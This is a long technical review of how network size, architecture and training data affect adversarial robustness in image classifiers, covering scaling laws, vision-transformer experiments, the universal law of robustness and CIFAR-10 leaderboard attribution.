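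The WRN-70-16 that held the earlier record, 70.69% under AutoAttack, was too large for its data by this rule. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a WRN-82-8 (79 million parameters) on more images and reached 71.59%. The best size isn't sharply defined, though. Halving the network and adding images to compensate takes only about 10% more compute, and the smaller network needs less compute to run.

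With the lowest-quality images, the best use of compute shifted towards larger networks, because more images helped little. In a separate fit for each image set, the best network size grew as compute^0.73 with the worst images and as compute^0.56 with one of the best sets.

The law predicts the TRADES loss, which mixes clean and robust accuracy, so it can't show how the two grow relative to each other. Two of the finished networks allow a rough comparison. From WRN-82-8 to the largest, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, clean accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.68% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.59% to 73.71%. Robust accuracy gained almost four times as many points, but the share of errors removed was about the same, 8% for clean and 7% for robust accuracy. The larger network was also trained on far more images, so the gains can't be attributed to size alone.

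### The predicted ceiling and its explanation

As N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches a floor. With perfect images (an FID of 0), the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. With images at an FID of 1.65, robust accuracy can reach at most 83.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images, compared with about 10²¹ for their largest network.

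The ceiling depends on the formula they chose. A second formula that also models overfitting to poor images has a loss floor of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. Both ceilings also assume that the relationship between loss and accuracy stays linear well beyond any network they trained. A ceiling between 85% and 90% is therefore a reasonable extrapolation.

Their explanation is that some attacked images no longer show the class they are labeled with. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. They judged 727 of these invalid because fewer than two of the four chose the original label and no person chose it confidently. About 39% of the invalid images clearly showed a different class after the attack. If people classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on all the attacked images is 90.46%,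 close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement is suggestive, but both figures are uncertain. Only three people, all from the research group, took part, and nobody tested the assumption that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. The images were also designed to fool the network, not people, so 90% may overstate how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. Still, if several per cent of attacked images are invalid, no network of any size can classify them correctly except by chance. This limits robust accuracy but not clean accuracy.

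### Networks with up to a billion parameters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers in four standard sizes, from ViT-B with 87 million parameters through ViT-L and ViT-H to ViT-g with about a billion. To save compute, they trained first on small images with one or two attack steps, then briefly on full-size images with three. For a ViT-B, using smaller images in the first stage cut that stage's compute to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.0 points.

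The training sets were the standard ImageNet-1K (1.28 million images), ImageNet-21K (13 million), LAION-400M (400 million) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion). The last two pair web images with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Images seen in training | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
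|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 0.29 billion | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 0.29 billion | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
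| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K alone, ViT-H gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy over ViT-L but only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, with more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K added and longer training, ViT-H gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 points of robust accuracy over ViT-L. Adding the more varied images of ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points even at equal compute.

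The comparison between ViT-L and ViT-H doesn't isolate the effect of network size. ViT-H used smaller image patches, two attack steps instead of one in the first stage of training, and smaller images when trained on ImageNet-21K. The extra attack step probably mattered little, since going from one step to two on a ViT-B lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.1 points.

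Trained on DataComp-1B with a final stage on larger images, ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and ViT-g reached 71.0%, a record at the time. Both had 83.9% clean accuracy. ViT-g's lead is only 60 of the 5,000 test images and comes from a single training run of each network, so it is weak evidence that robust accuracy keeps growing after clean accuracy stops.

With pretrained weights, a larger network can reach higher clean and robust accuracy without using more compute for adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) includes two ConvNeXts (modern convolutional networks) with 89 and 198 million parameters, both starting from pretrained weights and both with the patchified first layer replaced by a short stack of convolutions. Adversarial training of the larger one used slightly less compute because it ran for fewer epochs,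 yet its clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher (77.0% against 75.2%) and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 points higher (57.7% against 56.3%). This comparison excludes pretraining, which would normally take more compute for the larger network.

### Whether size pays without extra data

They do, up to a point. Wang and colleagues list two families of networks that other researchers trained adversarially on ImageNet-1K alone. When the networks grew from about 90 to about 200 million parameters, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.7 points for ConvNeXt and by 3.4 points for Swin, a transformer that processes images in small windows. The EfficientNets, also trained without extra data, gained far more, but they started from a much smaller network.

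In Wang and colleagues' vision transformers, robust accuracy had almost stopped improving with size by ViT-H, while clean accuracy was still rising. Extra training data restored the gain in robust accuracy, so the original training set was apparently too small for ViT-H to become more robust.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence is mixed on whether network size matters more with more data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it did once they added synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that small networks trained on many good images did worse than their law predicted, which also suggests that large datasets need large networks. But Gowal and colleagues' uniform Wide ResNets gained about as much robust accuracy from added size with 500,000 extra images as without them. Half a million images may be too few to show the effect, since the other two studies used between 1 million and 500 million.

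More data is usually a better choice than a larger network. The same ViT-L gained 7.5 points of robust accuracy from the web images and longer training, with about five times the compute. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K gained 2.2 points with a little over three times the compute.

### Which accuracy needs size more

The table puts the main comparisons on one scale. Its last column gives the share of errors that the larger network removed, first on clean images and then on attacked ones.

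| Comparison | Attack | Gain in points, clean / robust | Errors removed, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, SiLU, ImageNet | PGD-200 | 4.2 / 3.7 | 14% / 6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to B7, ImageNet | PGD-200 | 14.7 / 19.4 | 42% / 31% |
| ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 2.0 / 2.7 | 8% / 6% |
| Swin-B to Swin-L, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 2.7 / 3.4 | 11% / 8% |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, ImageNet-1K only | PGD-20 | 1.7 / 0.2 | 7% / 0.4% |
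| ViT-L to ViT-H, with ImageNet-21K | PGD-20 | 1.8 / 2.2 | 8% / 5% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.9 / 1.1 | 6% / 2% |

In five of the seven comparisons, robust accuracy gained more points than clean accuracy, but in all seven the larger network removed a greater share of the clean errors than of the robust errors. Removing a tenth of the robust errors therefore takes a larger increase in network size than removing a tenth of the clean errors. Attacked images that are impossible to classify explain only a little of this difference. If 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images were like this, WRN-70-16 would have removed 3% of the remaining robust errors instead of 2%, which is still half the share of clean errors it removed.

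Robust accuracy grows more slowly than clean accuracy mainly when the network is already large and the data is fixed, as with ViT-H on ImageNet-1K. It comes closest to matching the growth in clean accuracy when scaling starts from a very small network, as with the EfficientNets, or when the data grows along with the network.

Most of these comparisons use one training run per network, and no team tuned the training recipe separately for each size. Attack length also stayed the same across network sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns, for language models, that such tests support only limited conclusions, because giving the attacker more compute could change the result. If fooling larger networks takes longer attacks, the published gains in robust accuracy from size are too high.

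*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studied mostly small models that process both images and text, reports that using more compute at test time can improve results on clean inputs without improving them on attacked ones. That comparison did not vary network size, so it applies to network growth only by analogy.

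## What does theory predict about network size and robustness?

Theory predicts that a network needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than merely to fit it. No theorem yet predicts how much robust accuracy a larger network will gain, and some results for simplified networks suggest that extra width or depth harms robustness. The results conflict largely because they use different definitions of robustness and assume different kinds of training.

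### The universal law of robustness

The best-known result, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, Lip(f). This is the largest ratio of the size of a change in the output to the size of the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

Take n training examples with d input values each and labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a function f in the family fits the training data better than the noise level by a margin η, then with high probability

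$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise. Without noise, the family might include a smooth function that fits every example with few parameters.
- The inputs are well spread, a property called isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
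- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d. Otherwise a single huge number could act as an index into an enormous list of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that evades the law this way.

Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them with a constant Lipschitz constant takes roughly nd, which is d times as many.

### Why smoothness costs a factor of d

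Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the inputs are well spread in d dimensions. A function with Lipschitz constant L then stays within about L/√d of its average at nearly every input. For L = 1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is 0.018, while the two labels are 2 apart. The average can't be close to both labels, so to fit the data, the inputs with at least one of the labels must fall in a region that a random input hits with probability of only about exp(−d/L²).

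Fitting all n examples requires about n such accidents, which have a joint probability of about exp(−nd/L²). A family of N functions raises this probability by at most a factor of N, so it is likely to contain one that fits all the examples only if log N is at least nd/L². If we count nearly identical functions as one, a family with p bounded parameters has log N of about p. Therefore p must be at least nd/L², so L ≥ √(nd/p).

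Labels in real training sets are only partly random, but the same counting argument applies to the random part, because f must correlate with it to get training error below the noise level.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Placing a smooth bump of the right height around each training input gives a function with a constant Lipschitz constant. This construction needs n(d + 1) parameters, enough to store every input and its label.

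### The law applied to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The table gives √(nd/p) for three networks, ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise factor. The last column replaces 3,072 with an effective dimension of 40, which Bubeck and Sellke quote as an estimate for ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | √(nd/p), d = 3,072 | √(nd/p), d = 40 |
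|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | about 19 million | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 | 0.09 |

With the full dimension, WRN-28-10 has too few parameters for a Lipschitz constant of 1, while WRN-70-16 has enough. With an effective dimension of 40, all three networks have far more than enough. Images probably lie near a surface whose dimension is much lower than the number of pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with that lower dimension. They also warn that data confined to a small region behave as though their dimension were larger, so the right dimension is uncertain in both directions.

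A Lipschitz constant of 2 would not prevent robustness at the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The theorem scales its inputs so that the cube of possible images has a diagonal of 1, so changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.031. An attack of that length can move an output from +1 to the decision boundary at 0 only if the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 32, and the formula reaches 32 only for networks with fewer than about 150,000 parameters. This parameter threshold would be higher if real images were much closer together than points in the cube.

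The provable constants are weaker still. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the law with explicit but unoptimised constants. Its bound includes a factor of 1/512 and applies only if nη² is at least 4,096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin η must be at least 0.69. For labels of ±1, the noise can be that large only if at least 22% of the labels are flipped at random. Bubeck and Sellke suggest reading the noise as the share of a task that good models still get wrong, which is far below 22% on CIFAR-10. The figures in the table are therefore extrapolated from the formula's shape and do not follow from the theorem.

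### What the law leaves open

The law gives only a necessary condition for fitting noisy data smoothly. A network that meets it may still be easy to fool, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the smooth solution. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one kind of simplified network, with random, untrained features, stays non-robust however many parameters it has. Another kind becomes robust at about nd parameters, as the law suggests.

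WRN-A1 was at least as robust in the depth and width experiments, though its lower bound is nearly four times as high. The lower bound falls by a factor of 2.7 from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, yet the larger network gained only about one point of robust accuracy under basic TRADES.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, while the rule of one parameter per example predicts about 60,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the tenfold range for the effective dimension makes it easy to achieve. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, because the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance, while the experiments measured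 test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

For ImageNet they estimated that robust models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, ten to a thousand times more than the robust networks of the time had. That estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also quote a dimension of 40, which would give about 560 million parameters, fewer than the largest vision transformer that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially has. The law therefore can't settle whether today's ImageNet models are too small.

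The law also doesn't constrain a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite Rice and colleagues' early stopping as confirmation. Very large training sets may also keep a network from fitting the noise. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network was a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million synthetic images, even though the formula gives it a Lipschitz constant of about 65. A network trained on most images only once has little opportunity to memorise their noise, so the law probably doesn't constrain it.

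### Depth, compression and weaker assumptions

For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke derive a bound of order √(nd/(Dp)). At face value, this favours putting parameters into depth, as the CIFAR-10 searches do. But the factor D almost disappears if the product of the layers' weight norms stays moderate, which many training methods try to ensure. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that gains from the factor, so the bound may agree with the searches only because of how it was proved.

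Compressing a network does not avoid the law of robustness. Training a small network to imitate a large one improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one. If most weights are zero, the parameter count in the bound is essentially the number of non-zero weights.

The factor of d, which makes the law striking, comes entirely from assuming that images are spread out like Gaussian data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, and in Peter's account the bound for inputs in any bounded region is of order √(n/p), without d. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 this is about 0.04, a negligible requirement.

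Peter weakens the assumptions less drastically and keeps the factor. His version holds when smooth functions concentrate less tightly than under isoperimetry, provided the function family isn't too large for the number of samples. It also holds for mixtures whose components differ in spread, using the average spread instead of the worst. For a network with K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K, about 3.2 for CIFAR-10's ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input. He ran no experiments on trained networks.

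Peter also reports a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues on distance to the decision boundary. If a classifier with p parameters fits n samples, inputs lie on average within a distance of order p/(n√d) of its boundary. Keeping that distance constant takes about n√d parameters, which is 2.8 million on CIFAR-10, compared with 150 million under the original law. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table have more than 2.8 million parameters.

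### Average sensitivity, width and initialisation

Theorists had also reached opposite conclusions about width, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried to reconcile them in *Robustness in deep learning*. They measure how much a small random perturbation changes the output on average, estimated from the gradient. They call this perturbation stability, but "average sensitivity" is clearer because a larger value means a less stable network, the reverse of how Wu and colleagues use the term.

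The measure averages over images, random directions and random initial weights. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random perturbation typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst one of the same length. A network can therefore have low average sensitivity and still be easy to attack.

For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers of m units, d inputs and o outputs, the bound under He initialisation, a common way of setting the starting weights, is

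$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\epsilon} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

As the width m increases, the square root in the first term grows and the exponential shrinks. The term rises until m = L³/2 and then falls towards zero, leaving only a constant. The peak is at 32 units for four layers and 500 for ten. By this formula, extra width hurts robustness in narrow networks and helps in wide ones. With 28 layers the peak would be at about 11,000 units, so even wide deep networks might be in the range where extra width hurts, though the formula doesn't cover convolutions, residual connections or batch normalisation. The bound of Wu and colleagues has no peak and keeps growing with √m.

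The bound holds for lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. For two-layer networks whose weights move a lot, a separate bound falls steadily with width early in training, but it requires far more than n² units, where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion.

The effect of depth depends on the variance of the initial weights. ReLU discards about half of a signal's energy in each layer. He initialisation compensates with a variance of 2/m, and the bound then grows polynomially with depth. LeCun initialisation uses a variance of 1/m, which doesn't compensate for the loss and multiplies the bound by (√2/2)^(L−2), or 1/16 with ten layers.

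Depth therefore appears to help under LeCun initialisation, but the same shrinkage also makes the network's output smaller. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 16 divides its sensitivity by 16 and leaves every decision unchanged, so the result may be weak evidence about robustness to attack. The researchers note that the vanishing signal makes deep networks with this initialisation hard to train.

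They checked the predictions with fully connected networks on MNIST, using 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. As width increased, average sensitivity rose and then fell at every depth. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation. These networks were not adversarially trained. The main experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent on clean images for 50 epochs. The results confirm the theory for average sensitivity but don't explain why adversarially trained Wide ResNets benefit from width or depth.

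### Tasks that simple classifiers can't solve robustly

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which robust classifiers exist but must be more complex than accuracy on unperturbed inputs requires. In one task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input coordinate equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 10,000 coordinates, their sum averages 200 in the direction of y with a standard deviation of about 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

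An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 5,000 and reverse the answer every time. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial error under such attacks. A classifier that rounds each coordinate to ±1 before adding them undoes the attack completely and keeps its 98% accuracy, with rounding as the only extra complexity.

A second construction makes the gap in network size exponential. One input coordinate reveals the label, but its value is so small that an attack can erase it. The other coordinates determine the label through a function that no fast algorithm can compute. An accurate classifier needs only the small coordinate, while a robust one has to compute the hard function.

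Nakkiran also proved that, among linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, higher clean accuracy comes with lower accuracy under attack. The rounding classifier avoids this trade-off, so it comes from the simplicity of the linear classifiers and not from the task. This would explain why Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks failed only under adversarial training. It also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that their largest network lost less clean accuracy. Nakkiran offered only proofs about artificial tasks, so his results show that this explanation is possible but not that it holds for images.

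### Adversarial training in very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training brings a sufficiently wide ReLU network's training loss, under whatever attack the training uses, within a chosen tolerance of the best robust loss available near its starting weights. Ordinary convergence proofs fail here because the attack can change abruptly when the weights do. Gao, Cai and colleagues instead treated the attack as an opponent who picks a new loss function at every step, and used the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values.

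The required width grows at least as H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is the number of layers and ε here is the tolerance. For ten layers and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10²³ units, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee covers only the training loss against the attack used in training. It would explain the very low training loss of Mądry and colleagues' ten-times-wider network, but not its much weaker results on attacked test images.

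To prove convergence for deep ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues had to pull the weights back into a small region after each training step. They did not need to do this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, and they suspected that smooth activations would remove the need in deep networks too. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) then proved convergence for ReLU without pulling the weights back, so the requirement came from the method of proof and is not evidence that smooth activations train better.

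Gao and colleagues also proved a capacity requirement that resembles the universal law. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points to which it can assign every possible labelling. A family that can fit any labels on any n well-separated points in d dimensions, and keep those labels when the points are perturbed, has a VC dimension of order nd or more. Without perturbations, a family with a VC dimension of order n log n suffices. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million and n log n is about 540,000.

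A VC dimension of 150 million doesn't require 150 million parameters, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow with its number of layers as well as its weights. By the bounds that Gao and colleagues quote, a 28-layer network with about 420,000 parameters could reach that VC dimension, up to constants. They took their result as support for wider networks, though *Robustness in deep learning* cites the same paper for the view that capacity damages robustness. The width that Gao and colleagues' proof requires increases with depth. Their main text reports no experiments.

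### When extra parameters hurt

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) shows that extra parameters reduce robustness in a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed, random first layer and trained output weights. The data follow a linear rule plus noise, and adversarial training uses squared loss with Euclidean perturbations. The paper derives an exact formula for the error under attack as the number of hidden units N, the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in fixed proportion.

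Without an attack, the error is lowest when N/n is infinite. Under attack, with three examples per dimension, no label noise and a perturbation limit of up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and then increases. With 100 or more examples per dimension and a limit of 0.1, the error under attack can rise over the whole range of N/n. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the formula.

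At an attack limit of 1, adversarial training gives a larger error at every size than always predicting zero. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the task has become nearly impossible. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the true rule that generated the data has an error of about 2.6 under attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. The results for weak attacks are better evidence that extra parameters hurt.

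These results don't contradict the universal law, which applies only to functions that fit the training data below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may do better with a looser fit, and that a small model can have a low Lipschitz constant if it leaves some error. Their analysis would explain robust overfitting, and they see it as consistent with the falling stability that Wu and colleagues measured in wide networks. It doesn't match the overall trend in image classifiers, where wider networks usually had higher robust accuracy. The analysis uses a linear task, which gives extra units little to learn, and a frozen first layer, which can't learn robust features, so the harm from width may not carry over to networks that train every layer.

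### Recent bounds on the gap between training and test

Theoretical bounds on test error under attack have long grown with network width and depth, even where larger networks did better in experiments. Recent proofs remove much of that growth. Peter cites Xiao and colleagues (2024), who lower the bound for adversarially trained deep networks to match the best known one for ordinary training. *Concave Certificates* bounds the gap between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity independently of width, depth and the diameter of the data.

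The same paper's worst-case bound on test error depends on a distance that shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. At CIFAR-10's dimension, 50,000 images reduce that distance by less than half a per cent, so the bound is of little use for images unless their effective dimension is very low.

These bounds remove a reason to expect size to harm robustness, but they don't suggest that it helps. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* cites a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes extremely wide networks less robust. This agrees with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed.

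## How much leaderboard progress comes from architecture?

On CIFAR-10, architecture accounts for roughly 5% to 20% of the rise in robust accuracy on the public leaderboard, and nearly all of that share comes from network size. Training recipes account for almost half of the rise, and extra data for most of the rest. The range for architecture is wide because the credit given to a change depends on which changes came before it. On ImageNet, architecture probably matters more, but published comparisons mix its effect with those of pretraining and the training recipe.

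### The 2020 record

In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with extra data from 59.53% to 65.88%, using a WRN-70-16. The earlier record came from a 2019 WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional images. Gowal and colleagues reached 62.80% with a network of that size, so the larger network gave 3.08 of the 6.35 points and all the other changes together gave 3.27.

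The other changes included SiLU, weight averaging and better use of the extra images. Gowal and colleagues also tested each change alone, on a WRN-28-10 with standard adversarial training. The table compares the sums of these separate gains with the gain from all the changes together. Gains are in points of robust accuracy under the group's combined attack suite.

| Change | With 500,000 extra images | CIFAR-10 only |
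|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of the standard loss | +1.04 | +1.11 |
| weight averaging | +0.73 | +1.51 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +1.13 | +0.60 |
| a new selection of extra images | +0.71 | |
| 70% extra images in each batch instead of 50% | +0.95 | |
| batches of 512 images instead of 128 | | +0.88 |
| sum of the separate gains | 4.56 | 4.10 |
| gain from all changes together | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The combined gain comes from a WRN-28-10 in the middle column and a WRN-34-20 in the last. In both columns it is within 0.25 points of the sum of the individual gains, so these changes hardly interfere with one another. The match is partly luck, since each entry has noise of about 0.25 points.

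The earlier record holder already used TRADES, so none of the 6.35-point improvement comes from adopting that loss. SiLU contributes 1.13 points and the larger network 3.08, so architecture accounts for 4.2 points, or about two thirds of the improvement.

Without extra data, the same calculation gives the network a very different share of the gain, about a quarter. The previous best was a WRN-34-20 at 53.74%. Gowal and colleagues reached 56.86% with a WRN-34-20 and 57.20% with a WRN-70-16, so the larger network added only 0.34 of the 3.46 points. SiLU added another 0.60.

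Size contributed so little here because the previous record holder was already large. A WRN-70-16 has 7.3 times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10 but only 1.4 times as many as a WRN-34-20. How much of a new record's improvement comes from size therefore depends heavily on which network held the previous record.

Neither calculation attributes any progress to extra data, because the old and new records in each pair used the same kind of data. Yet the same team's WRN-70-16 gained 8.7 points from the extra images, more than the record's entire 6.35-point improvement. The choice of images also matters. Increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but a further increase to a million lowered it by 0.2 points, probably because the added images resembled CIFAR-10 less.

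### Credit depends on the order of changes

Suppose a researcher makes two changes, A and B, and R is the robust accuracy with a given set of changes. The credit for A is

$$R(A) - R(\text{none}) \;\;\text{if A comes first}, \qquad R(A, B) - R(B) \;\;\text{if A comes last}$$

The two values agree only if A helps equally with and without B. The separate gains in the 2020 study came close to meeting this condition, but the gains from the loss function and the architecture depend on each other.

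*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compares Wide ResNets with its own family, RobustResNet, pairing networks that use about the same compute. It trains them with the standard adversarial training loss, TRADES, and MART. MART resembles TRADES but gives more weight to misclassified images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step C&W attack, averaged over three runs.

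| Wide ResNet → RobustResNet | Standard loss | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 → A1 | 50.97% → 56.06% (+5.1) | 53.15% → 55.72% (+2.6) | 52.88% → 54.42% (+1.5) |
| WRN-34-12 → A2 | 51.36% → 56.99% (+5.6) | 53.53% → 56.74% (+3.2) | 53.11% → 55.51% (+2.4) |
| WRN-46-14 → A3 | 52.95% → 57.60% (+4.7) | 54.19% → 57.29% (+3.1) | 54.32% → 56.52% (+2.2) |
| WRN-70-16 → A4 | 50.52% → 57.85% (+7.3) | 54.52% → 57.90% (+3.4) | 54.37% → 57.55% (+3.2) |

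Moving from a WRN-28-10 with the standard loss (50.97%) to RobustResNet-A1 with TRADES (55.72%) gains 4.75 points. If the architecture changes first, it adds 5.09 points and TRADES then subtracts 0.34. If the loss changes first, TRADES adds 2.18 points and the architecture adds 2.57. The architecture therefore accounts for either 107% or 54% of the gain, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders attributes 3.8 points to the architecture and 0.9 to the loss, but this hides the main finding, that TRADES helps the Wide ResNet but not RobustResNet-A1.

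The order of the three losses also reverses between WRN-28-10, where the standard loss is worst, and RobustResNet-A1, where it is best. A team that tested losses only on Wide ResNets would have concluded that TRADES is better in general.

The architecture's gain under the standard loss is probably overstated, for two reasons. All networks used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, and Pang and colleagues had found that raising it to 5×10⁻⁴ improved a WRN-34-10 with the standard loss by 3.5 points under AutoAttack. A better setting might therefore close much of the five-point gap. The 50.52% for WRN-70-16 also looks doubtful, because it is lower than the figure for WRN-28-10 even though the larger network is 1.7 points better under PGD-20. The gain of 7.3 points is thus probably too high.

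The ranking also depends on the attack. On WRN-28-10, MART beats TRADES by 1.8 points under PGD-20 (57.69% against 55.90%), but MART is 0.3 points behind under the C&W attack. Gowal and colleagues had already found that MART makes networks look stronger under PGD-20 than they are.

### What the redesigned block contributes

The RobustResNets combine the depth and width rule with a new residual block, RobustResBlock. This block replaces the two 3×3 convolutions of a Wide ResNet block with a bottleneck, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 convolution and another 1×1 convolution restores it afterwards. Normalisation and activation come before each convolution.

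The 3×3 convolution inside the bottleneck splits its channels in two ways. Aggregated convolution divides them into four groups and processes them separately. Hierarchical convolution divides them into eight parts and adds the output of each part to the input of the next, so later parts respond to a larger area of the image.

The last component is a modified squeeze-and-excitation module. The usual module averages each channel over the whole image, computes a weight w between 0 and 1 for the channel and multiplies the channel x by it. In adversarial training this module lowered accuracy under the C&W attack by 0.55 points, although it normally helps in ordinary training. The researchers suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much, and they added the input back to the output:

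$$x + w\,x = (1 + w)\,x$$

The module can then scale a channel by a factor between 1 and 2 but can't switch it off. With this change, the module raised accuracy by up to 0.98 points instead of lowering it.

The next table shows the effect of adding the components one at a time to a network with the depth and width of WRN-70-16, trained with TRADES. The compute stays at about 39 billion FLOPs.

| Block | CIFAR-10, C&W | Gain | CIFAR-100, C&W | Gain |
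|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic block | 54.52% | | 27.24% | |
| bottleneck | 55.07% | +0.55 | 28.61% | +1.37 |
| + aggregated convolution | 55.53% | +0.46 | 28.80% | +0.19 |
| + hierarchical convolution | 56.94% | +1.41 | 29.65% | +0.85 |
| + modified squeeze-and-excitation | 57.78% | +0.84 | 29.91% | +0.26 |

The hierarchical convolution gives the largest gain on CIFAR-10, and the bottleneck does on CIFAR-100. The gain attributed to each change also depends on the order in which the changes are added. For example, aggregated convolution lowers robustness when added to the basic block. The bottleneck does worse than the basic block in small networks and better only in large ones.

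The new block raised accuracy from 54.52% to 57.78%. RobustResNet-A4, which uses the same block and allocates its depth and width by the rule, reached 57.90%. The rule added only 0.12 points once the block was in place, but it cut the parameters from 270 million to 147 million. The paper's summary similarly reports gains over Wide ResNets under AutoAttack of about 3 points from the block alone, about 2.5 from the depth and width rule alone, and a little over 3.5 from the two together. The block therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the combined gain if it is added first and about 30% if it is added after the rule.

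### Automated architecture search

Some teams have used a search algorithm to design the block. The algorithm tries combinations of operations and connections within a small cell, and the network repeats the best cell many times. RobNet samples its cells from one large shared network, while AdvRush also rewards cells whose loss changes smoothly as the image changes.

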